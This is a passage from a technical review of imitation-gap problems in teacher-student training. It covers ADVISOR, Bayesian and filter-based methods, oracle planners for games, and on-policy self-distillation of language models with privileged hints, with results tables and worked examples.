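Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, which imitates the teacher only where the student could in principle reproduce its choices. Elsewhere the student learns from rewards. Training works as follows:

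1. A second output of the student's network, the auxiliary actor, learns only to imitate the teacher, using the student's observations.
2. At each position, training measures the distance d between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary actor's prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. It converts this distance into a weight, w = e^(−αd), where the designers choose α.
4. The student minimizes the average of w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss).

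With four doors, the best the auxiliary actor can do is give each unlocked door a probability of one third, so d is log 3, or about 1.1. If α is 4, the weight is 1/81, and the student chooses a door almost entirely by its rewards. The code, however, never changes, so the auxiliary actor can learn it. Presumably the teacher supplies the code whenever the student has chosen the first door, so the weight there rises towards 1 and the student copies the teacher.

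The table shows scores on the doors and on three versions of a maze in which stepping on lava ends the game. The highest possible score in the mazes is 1. Each score is the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings.

| Method | Doors | Lava maze | Teacher gives random advice near the goal | Maze is dark until the agent uses a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
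| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Both, in sequence or in fixed proportions | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

In the dark maze, the teacher knows the way and never touches the switch, so the student cannot learn to use it by copying. ADVISOR succeeds because the teacher's moves look random to a student in the dark, which lowers the weight on imitation and leaves the student free to explore.

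Weihs and colleagues designed several of these tasks to produce an imitation gap, so ADVISOR's large gains on them are unsurprising. ADVISOR also did well on a standard task, navigating to a given spot in simulated homes, where it succeeded 88.2% of the time, against 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. On an object-finding task, its success rate was twice that of reinforcement learning a tenth of the way through training, but slightly lower at the end, at 29.9% against 31.6%.

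ADVISOR can fail in games with opponents because it measures only how well the student can predict the teacher. Suppose the teacher learned Kuhn poker by self-play with both cards visible. When it holds J in the second seat and the opponent checks, it also checks, whether the opponent has Q or K, because an opponent who can see the J would call any bluff. The auxiliary actor predicts this perfectly, so the imitation weight is 1 and the student learns never to bluff.

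A teacher that saw both cards but trained against honest opponents would bluff with J against Q and check against K. The auxiliary actor couldn't predict that choice, so the student would learn from its own results whether to bluff. ADVISOR can therefore compensate for the teacher's extra information, but it can't detect that the teacher trained against different opponents from those the student will face.

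### Copying the teacher's goal instead of its actions

ADVISOR needs a reward to learn from when it stops imitating. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where designers have only recordings of an expert, without a reward signal. In one example, a fruit-picking robot learns from people, who can squeeze a fruit to check whether it is ripe. A robot that can only see should instead turn the fruit and look at every side, which the people never do.

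A version of a well-known puzzle illustrates the problem. Opening one of two doors earns 10 points because it hides gold, and opening the other loses 100 because it hides a tiger. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. An expert who already knows where the tiger is never listens. A student that copies the expert doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages −45 points, while a student that listens first earns 9.

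Their method, BIG, works in three phases:

1. Use the recordings to infer a probability distribution over the rewards that the expert might be pursuing.
2. Add the designers' own estimate of what exploratory actions cost, since the expert never demonstrated them.
3. Find the policy that does best on average given the remaining uncertainty, including the uncertainty about which door hides the tiger.

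The second phase is necessary because many rewards are consistent with the same recordings, including some that heavily penalize anything the expert didn't do. The method therefore depends on the designers' estimate, although a rough one can be enough. In the tiger puzzle, listening is better than guessing whenever the penalty for listening is below 55. Designers of game programs usually have less need for this method, because the simulator computes the score.

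### When the student can work out what the teacher sees

An imitation gap arises only if the student remains uncertain about something that matters to the teacher. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, studied when this uncertainty is harmless. They began by proving that copying can fail in a problem with a single decision, two hidden states, two possible observations and two actions. This is about as small as such a problem can be. Here is one such problem, where the two states are equally likely and the observation reveals nothing:

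| Hidden state | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The teacher goes left in A and right in B, and always earns 1. The student copies the teacher by going left half the time and right half the time, and earns 0.725 on average. It could have earned 0.95 by always going right, but the teacher's moves don't show that left is only slightly better than right in A and much worse in B.

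In general, Cai and colleagues show that the student can fall short of the best honest policy by at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε can be any small positive number, and γ measures how much the observations reveal about the state, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Unlimited data doesn't remove this loss. DAgger can't remove it either, because the loss doesn't depend on whose games the student learns from.

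The loss can disappear when γ is 1. Cai and colleagues found that a weaker requirement, which they call the deterministic filter condition, is also sufficient. A problem satisfies it if a player who remembers every observation and action can always work out the exact hidden state, even if the current observation alone doesn't reveal it. For example, a player who knows where a hidden piece starts and exactly how each action moves it can always work out its position without seeing it.

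Under this condition, copying works in three steps. Designers train a teacher on the full state. They train a decoder on simulator records to infer each state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The student runs the decoder and makes the teacher's move for the state it infers. If the decoder makes one or more mistakes in at most a fraction ε of H-step games, the student scores at most H × ε less than the teacher.

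Both the number of training games and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without privileged information, some of these problems need a number of games that grows exponentially with how far back the player must look to identify the state. The results of eight small tests, with two or three hidden states each, were consistent with the theory. The copied policy had the highest average reward in all eight, although some of its leads were tiny.

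Poker doesn't satisfy the condition, because no history of bets reveals the opponent's card for certain. Cai and colleagues extend their result to games in which each player can individually work out the full state, but players in such games have no private information to bluff about. Jaipur comes close to satisfying this condition, since an attentive player knows most of the opponent's hand. Cai and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard when the players can work out the state only by pooling what they know, so researchers expect no efficient method to exist for such games.

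### Averaging values instead of moves

For problems where copying fails, Cai and colleagues use their belief-averaging critic. Training updates the policy by

new π(a | z) ∝ old π(a | z) × exp( η × Σ over s of b(s) × Q(z, s, a) )

Here z is the player's recent observations and actions, b(s) is the estimated belief about the hidden state, Q is the critic's estimate and η is the step size.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds Q and faces a bet from an opponent who follows the equilibrium. Calling and folding have the same average value, so the update leaves the calling probability unchanged, as it should at an equilibrium. A student copying the see-everything teacher would instead call a quarter of the time, which is how often the bettor holds J.

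Training with an ordinary asymmetric critic updates the policy only for histories that occurred in the training games. Cai and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, the number of games this method needs grows faster than any polynomial in some problems. Their version updates the policy for every possible z at once. If the observations reveal enough about the state, it needs only a polynomial number of games, although its computing time still grows somewhat faster than polynomially.

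The method learns the belief by sending policies that can see the state to visit as many hidden states as possible. For games, its guarantee requires that the belief, given what all players know, doesn't depend on how the players chose their earlier moves. Poker violates this requirement because what a bet reveals depends on how often the bettor bluffs.

### Noisy motors and walking robots

Many robot tasks fall between the two cases, because camera images reveal most of the hidden state but not all of it. Song and colleagues studied a model in which each observation identifies the state except with a small probability δ, when it may be misleading. The student sees only the last L observations and actions.

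They found that copying depends on how randomly the hidden state changes. If it changes deterministically, every new observation narrows down the possibilities, and the student's loss is at most

(a constant × δ) + 2H√S × (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps and S the number of states. The first term comes from early steps, before the student has seen much. The second shrinks as the student's memory grows. If δ is 1%, each additional observation in memory multiplies it by about 0.28.

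Random changes in the state can make old observations useless. If the state is completely random at every step, the student can rely only on the current observation, and it will misread about a fraction δ of states no matter how much it remembers. Its behaviour then differs from the teacher's roughly in proportion to δ × H. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this case easily, because each step is a separate problem and the agent can learn the best action for each observation.

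Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker that had to run, and on a simulated dog and humanoid that had to walk. The teacher saw the exact state, and the student normally saw the last three camera images. Images show a limb's position much better than its speed. A network trained to guess the state from images had an error of 0.006 for the left elbow's angle and 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

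Without added noise, DAgger gave the best final performance on all three tasks, and it learned faster than reinforcement learning from images. Behaviour cloning did about as well only on the walker task. Song and colleagues then added random noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Reinforcement learning's lead over DAgger generally grew as the noise increased. Giving the agent more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though it made training longer, but it did not help the student that copied the teacher. Each experiment had five runs.

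The amount of randomness may also matter in card games. In trick-taking games, the deal is fixed and every card played narrows down what the opponents hold. In Mahjong, opponents draw a new hidden tile on every turn, which keeps adding uncertainty about their hands. This may be another reason simple distillation worked poorly for Suphx, although its designers attributed the problem to the strength of the oracle.

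### Teachers that are easier to copy

A student can copy a teacher more easily if the teacher acts similarly in states that look alike. Song and colleagues tried to train such teachers by adding noise to their motors. An agent that can't control its movements exactly has to choose actions that leave a margin for error, and those actions are more likely to suit neighbouring states too.

In one experiment, teachers were trained with five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.5, and each was used to train a student for an environment with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. Students also tended to do better when they could predict their teacher's actions more accurately.

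The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no noise. In that case, the best teacher was the one trained without noise. Song and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept, and their explanation of why it helps doesn't guarantee a gain in general.

A more thorough approach trains the teacher and student together and adapts the teacher to what the student can follow, as in a method Warrington and colleagues developed in 2021. In the door example, suppose the teacher is penalized whenever the student can't predict its choice. If the penalty is more than 1, opening the door with a reward of 2 becomes worth less than 1, so the teacher enters the code at the first door instead, which the student can copy exactly.

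However, the penalty limits what the teacher gains from seeing more. A teacher that must always be predictable can use only the policies open to an honest player, so it must solve the honest player's problem. Its hidden information can still make learning faster, for example through a critic. The method also requires a teacher that can learn, so Weihs and colleagues couldn't use it with their teachers, which were fixed programs that calculate the shortest path.

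### An oracle planner and its student

*Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (Boney, Ilin and colleagues, 2020) applied teacher-student training to two video games. In Clash Royale, two players place troops and buildings on a board to destroy each other's towers, and neither sees the other's cards. In Pommerman, four players try to blow each other up with bombs. Little is hidden in Pommerman, only the bonus items inside walls and the items that other players have picked up.

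The teacher is a search program that reads the full state of the game. In Clash Royale, it looks 50 steps (25 seconds) ahead and tries promising moves for both players more often than unpromising ones. It then scores the final position by letting the troops already on the board fight on, with neither player adding more.

A program like GIB would deal the hidden cards many times at random and average the results. The engines of these two games don't allow this, so Boney and colleagues train the student's network to average the oracle's choices instead. They acknowledge that this is not optimal, and it can introduce strategy fusion into the student's play.

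The Pommerman student learns to predict the planner's move, so it averages moves. The Clash Royale student predicts the planner's estimate of each move's chance of winning and plays the move with the highest prediction, so it averages payoffs, like the Kuhn poker player that always calls with Q.

In Pommerman, each program played 400 games against three copies of a rule-based program:

| Player | Wins | Draws | Losses |
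|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle planner | 51.3% | 29.0% | 18.2% |
| Student trained with DAgger | 23.3% | 22.5% | 54.2% |
| Student trained by cloning | 17.4% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Rule-based program | 19.2% | 23.4% | 57.4% |

The DAgger student trained on only 500 games, but it won less than half as often as its teacher. Its lead over the rule-based program is small enough that it could be due to chance. Boney and colleagues write that the student outperforms a planner that uses standard tree search. It did outperform one version of that planner, which won 18% to 21% of its games, but not a version that also played out random continuations, which won 37% to 41%.

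The student is weaker than the planner both because it lacks the hidden information and because it has to choose each move in one step, while the planner runs 100 simulations per move. Pommerman hides so little that the second cause may account for much of the difference. Training a student in the same way but with the full state would have separated the two causes, but the team did not report such a test.

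The Clash Royale student did better. After 300 training battles, it won 71.4% of its games (with a margin of 8.8 points) against a program that had learned from 76 million frames of skilled human play. The planner, which could see everything, beat the student 93.4% of the time. The experiments concentrated on a single beginner deck of eight cards, while the program based on human play had learned from games with many different decks, so the comparison probably favours the student. A fixed deck also makes the opponent's cards much easier to guess.

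The planner's imagined opponents also see all the cards, which brings opponent mismatch into the training data. Boney and colleagues point out that skilled Clash Royale players hold cards back to surprise their opponents, much like bluffing. A planner gains nothing by doing this when its imagined opponent knows every card, so its student gets no examples of it to copy. In the tests, the student played only against fixed programs, none of which was trained to exploit a player who never holds cards back.

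## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer

The Clash Royale student learned from a separate planner, but a language model can learn from a copy of itself whose prompt includes the solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and use it to train models on maths problems.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. OPSD works as follows:

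1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Its prompt contains the problem, a worked solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing, but reads the student's attempt and gives its own next-token probabilities at every point.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

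This resembles DAgger, where the teacher labels positions that the student reached by itself.

### One update, step by step

Write x for the problem, y∗ for the solution and ŷ for the student's attempt. The loss is

average over positions n of Σ over tokens v of p_T(v) × log [ p_T(v) / p_S(v) ]

The student's probability p_S(v) depends on x and the part of ŷ before position n. The teacher's probability p_T(v) also depends on y∗. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

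Zhao and colleagues' example prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's copy adds that the derivative is 6x + 2 and the answer 14. Suppose the student has written 6x + 2 and may either stop there or wrongly carry on with − 5:

| Next step | Student | Teacher | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.44 |
| Carry on with − 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

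The loss at this position is 0.33. Gradient descent changes each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is +0.35 for stopping and −0.35 for carrying on. If the update is applied directly to the scores with a step size of 1, the student's probability of stopping rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The correction is the same whichever token the student wrote.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each attempt one reward and learns nothing from a batch when every attempt is wrong, while OPSD gets a training signal from every token.

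Zhao and colleagues also cap each token's term in the loss. Without the cap, stylistic words such as connectives produced much larger differences than numbers and operators did, and dominated training.

They tested OPSD on Qwen3, a family of open models that can either answer directly or first write a long passage of trial and error, called thinking mode. The student wrote its training attempts directly, while the teacher scored them in thinking mode. The tests also used thinking mode. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

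| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best checkpoint | Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 37.7% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 62.7% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 64.0% |

OPSD used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. But the best-checkpoint figures are somewhat optimistic, and the gain after 100 steps was small for the two larger models.

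### How this differs from a game oracle

These tasks usually have no opponent, so opponent mismatch can't arise. The student never receives the solution, so there is no input mismatch either.

The hidden information also differs in that a student with enough skill and time could work it out alone. The answer to a maths problem follows from the problem, whereas a poker player can't deduce the opponent's card.

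An imitation gap can still arise when a problem has several valid solutions, because the student can't tell from the problem which one the teacher has read. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, replaced one valid solution with another and kept everything else fixed. The teacher's probabilities changed substantially, although the student could not tell the two cases apart.

The hint is often the answer itself, so the teacher has little need to check its work. For the same reason, the expert in the tiger puzzle never listens at the doors.

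### Hints for agents

Language models also work as agents, which call software tools over many turns. Companies often hide their best models' reasoning, so other developers can see which tools a strong agent called but not why. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, turned such records into hints for a weaker model's teacher. They made three kinds:

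- every tool call with its inputs
- only the names of the tools
- a summary that the weaker model wrote after reading the record

Their main method, π-Distill, trains teacher and student together as one network, with the hint present or absent. The teacher makes the attempts, and training raises α × (teacher's objective) + (1 − α) × (student's objective), where

teacher's objective = average reward − β × D(teacher ‖ student)

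student's objective = average of [ (student's probability / teacher's probability) × reward ] − β × D(teacher ‖ student)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is its weight. The first penalty keeps the teacher close to what the student would do, much like penalizing a teacher for choices its student can't predict. The ratio corrects for the student learning from the teacher's attempts.

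They also tested a version of OPSD in which the student makes the attempts and earns the task's reward minus a penalty for departing from the teacher.

The tests covered travel planning and simulated customer service. With Qwen3-8B, π-Distill and OPSD both beat the usual recipe of imitating a strong agent and then applying reinforcement learning, even when the recipe could use the strong agent's full reasoning. Across three models, π-Distill beat it consistently and OPSD only in some cases. Transfer was harder when a hint made the teacher behave very differently from the student, and weaker models often couldn't use a hint without first learning how.

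Unlike a maths solution, some of these hints contain information that the student cannot work out by reasoning. For example, a recorded tool call may contain a customer's order number, which the student can learn only by looking it up. A teacher that already has the number might skip the lookup.

### π-Play: a hint from self-play

Hints usually come from people or stronger models. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets them from self-play between copies of one model that can search Wikipedia. An examiner searches for facts, builds a question from them and records the steps it took. The teacher sees this record, while the student sees only the question.

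If the student is correct on k of n attempts, the examiner's reward is (n − k)/(n − 1), or zero when k is 0 or n. With five attempts, the reward is 1 for one correct answer and 1/4 for four. The examiner therefore learns to write questions that the student answers correctly only some of the time. It also gets a small reward for mixing reasoning with searches. Training rewards the student for correct answers and penalizes it for departing from the teacher, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's own.

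Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several kinds of hint and added up its scores on seven question-answering tests:

| What the teacher saw | Total score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 265.5 |
| The answer | 264.1 |
| The answer and the number of search steps needed | 266.9 |
| A random half of the examiner's route | 273.1 |
| The full route | 277.2 |

The answer alone didn't help, but the full route added 11.7 points in total, or about 1.7 per test. The trained model searched 1.9 times per question, compared with 2.4 for a model trained by ordinary self-play. With Qwen3-8B, the total score was 280.3, compared with 274.9 for ordinary self-play and 242.8 for a program trained on labelled questions.

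The route contains facts that the model may not know, so it could plausibly teach more than a maths solution does. But the comparison has no teacher that sees the route to a different question, so part of the gain could come from showing the teacher an example of good searching.

### Losing the habit of checking

Several groups found that OPSD can make a model worse at long reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models on attempts written in thinking mode, and all five got worse on the three competitions. The drops ranged from 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.8 points for an OLMo model.

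Further tests with Qwen3-1.7B showed that the solution was part of the cause:

| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |

The students' answers had become shorter. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the students matched or beat the original models. At 32,000 tokens or more, they only matched the originals or did worse. A teacher that reads the solution can do well with a short answer, but the student learned to write short answers without having the solution.

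Kaur and colleagues traced this to points where the text could go several ways, which they define as those where no next token has a probability above 0.25. Giving the teacher the full solution cut the typical share of such points from about 8.3% to 3.5%. It also made words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often begin a correction, less likely, while a teacher without the solution made them more likely. Students trained by the teacher with the solution less often checked their work or changed course. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage.

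However, suppressing these words may not be what makes the students worse. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) found that hints discouraged these words on average in two kinds of training, but one kind improved students and the other made them worse. Weakening the loss at these words barely changed how often students used them.

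With the same problems and hints, the student improved when trained on its short, direct attempts and got worse when trained on its long attempts in thinking mode. This held for Qwen3-1.7B and for SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. But training covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, so the long attempts were mostly unsupervised, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of thinking mode.

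### Is the solution needed?

Between August and November 2026, several groups tested whether OPSD students learn anything from the solution. They changed or removed what the teacher saw and measured how much of the gain remained.

One control gives the teacher a solution to a different problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) did this with three sizes of Qwen3 and told the teacher that the example was not a hint for the current problem. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) ran a similar control with Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They also tested a teacher in thinking mode that saw no solution, as did Zhang, Chow and colleagues. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher a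 larger model's incorrect solution to the current problem.

The table shows gains over the untrained model in percentage points. Benchmarks and test settings differ between studies, so only the last two columns within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Teacher's mode | What the control teacher saw | Gain with correct solution | Gain with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | thinking | another problem's solution | +3.6 | +4.3 |
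| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | direct | another problem's solution | +4.4 | +7.4 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | direct | another problem's solution | +10.7 | +21.0 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-8B | direct | another problem's solution | +23.9 | +32.0 |
| Shrestha and Tessier | Qwen3-8B | thinking | no solution | +23.8 | +24.7 |
| Zhang, Chow and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | thinking | no solution | +3.1 | +1.8 |
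| Radevski and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | thinking | incorrect solution | +1.95 | +1.95 |

The controls kept at least half of the gain in every row and often did better than the correct solution. The exception is the polished solution in Zhang, Chow and colleagues' experiment, which added 1.3 points, a difference that was not significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of hint. In SmolLM3-3B, a complete record of the reasoning added 2 points after 50 training steps, but by step 100 every version of the student was worse than the untrained model.

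Not every hint works. In tests by Ichihara and colleagues, replacing maths examples with physics problems significantly reduced accuracy and caused many answers to loop without ending. With Qwen3-4B in direct mode, a teacher that saw only the problem lowered accuracy from about 19% to 1%.

The hint had a larger role in Radevski and colleagues' experiment. A larger model's solutions helped more than the student's own, whether or not they were correct. On problems with images, the larger model's correct solutions added 3.7 points, its incorrect ones 3.0 and the student's own correct solutions 1.0. Solutions to other problems produced a much weaker training signal on the image problems, 0.04 against 0.15, but they measured that signal before training and did not train a student on it. The incorrect solutions may also have been nearly correct, since the larger model had solved all of those problems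 at least once. In addition, 69% of the student's attempts ran out of tokens before stating an answer, so a wrong final answer had little chance to do harm.

### What the teacher does with the solution

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested the teacher separately from the student. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 12 attempts, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, while seeing a solution to another problem raised it to 1.4%. When the teacher had to continue an attempt that already contained an error, seeing the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%.

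But OPSD's teacher has to judge the student's text rather than write its own. Across three model sizes, a teacher given the solution detected an error in only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained one. It could evidently reach the right answer without identifying where the student went wrong.

Students trained to answer directly scored higher when their thinking teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. The difference was 1.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which could be due to chance, 15.2 for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-8B. The two groups differed little when tested in thinking mode.

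Qiu and Agarwal call this reasoning arbitrage, meaning that the model's direct mode learns from its thinking mode, which was already better. Scores from separate studies fit this explanation. Without training, Qwen3-8B scores about 76% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode and between 25% and 28% when it answers directly. Shrestha and Tessier's student, taught with solutions to other problems, reached 71.9% when answering directly. The training may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had in its thinking mode.

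### When training moves away from the teacher

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* that capping the loss can reverse the direction of training. In the derivative example, the term for stopping is 0.44, above the usual cap of 0.05. Small changes to a capped term do not affect the loss. Only the term for − 5 can still change it, and the loss falls if the student makes that mistake more likely.

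They prove that the capped loss moves the student towards this target:

- for a token above the cap, Q × p_S(v)
- for any other token, p_T(v) + Q × p_S(v)

Q is the teacher's total probability on the tokens above the cap. In the example, Q is 0.95, so the target for stopping is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The student already gives stopping a probability of 0.60, so training lowers the probability of the step the teacher favours.

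A cap of 0.05 takes effect only where teacher and student disagree strongly. In experiments by He and colleagues, a cap of 0.0000001 applied to almost every token that the teacher favoured more than the student did. With this cap, Qwen3-8B moved steadily away from its teacher. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200. Without a cap, students moved closer to the teacher, wrote less and got worse.

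They then trained students to move away from the teacher, using a target proportional to p_S²/p_T or a gentler version of it. Qwen3-8B reached 73.8%, compared with 71.5% when the teacher saw solutions to unrelated problems. The strongest version made answers so long that by step 60 every one hit the 32,000-token limit and the score fell to zero.

He et al. conclude that the teacher controls how much the student thinks but gives it no knowledge. Their evidence comes from one 30-problem competition and one training run per setting, with the teacher and student always in direct mode. It doesn't rule out the student learning from the solution in other conditions.

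The cap may also explain an apparent contradiction. Qiu and Agarwal, with a cap of 0.05, found no lasting gain when the teacher, the student's attempts and the test all used the same mode. Shrestha and Tessier used the same tiny cap as He and colleagues for their teacher in direct mode and also found large gains. An experiment that varied only the cap would test this.

Other differences make the studies hard to compare. A student tested in direct mode has far more room to improve than one tested in thinking mode. Some groups report the best checkpoint and others a fixed one. The competitions have only 30 problems each. The subject matters too, since Shrestha and Tessier's method gained only half a point on average when they trained on science problems with the correct solution. Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters solving maths problems.

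### Proposed remedies

Most remedies limit how much the teacher's route through a problem shapes the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of OPSD, describes three:

- Purified OPSD runs a second teacher that sees the answer without the problem. Whatever this teacher favours comes from the answer and not from reasoning about the problem, so training removes it from the signal.
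- A rubric can replace the solution. The teacher then sees the criteria for a good answer, which many lines of reasoning can satisfy.
- DemoPSD follows the teacher where its probabilities are close to the student's and ignores it where they are far apart.

Qiu and Agarwal found that Purified OPSD helped students keep their gains during longer training.

Saadi and Wang average the teacher's probabilities over partial views of the solution, so that no single wording or order of steps dominates. This consistently worked better than using a teacher that saw the full solution, in both maths and science.

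Shorter hints can be enough. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens, with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a strategy, a way of looking at the problem or its category. Average best scores on the three competitions were:

| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Best short hint | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 42.1% |
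| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 66.8% |

The best kind of hint differed between model sizes, and each figure comes from one training run. The comparison doesn't include a teacher without a hint, so it ranks the hints but doesn't measure how much any of them helps.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) uses no outside solutions. The student attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. The shortest correct attempt becomes the teacher's hint, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities along the early part of its longest wrong attempt. If a fraction p of the attempts is correct, the distillation term of the loss has a weight proportional to 4p(1 − p), which is greatest when half succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

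The method adds this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, and it scored higher than reinforcement learning alone in all nine combinations of model and competition. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 65.6%, against 64.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 64.8% for OPSD with a supplied solution. OPSD did better overall with the two smaller models, perhaps because those models' own correct attempts make less reliable hints.
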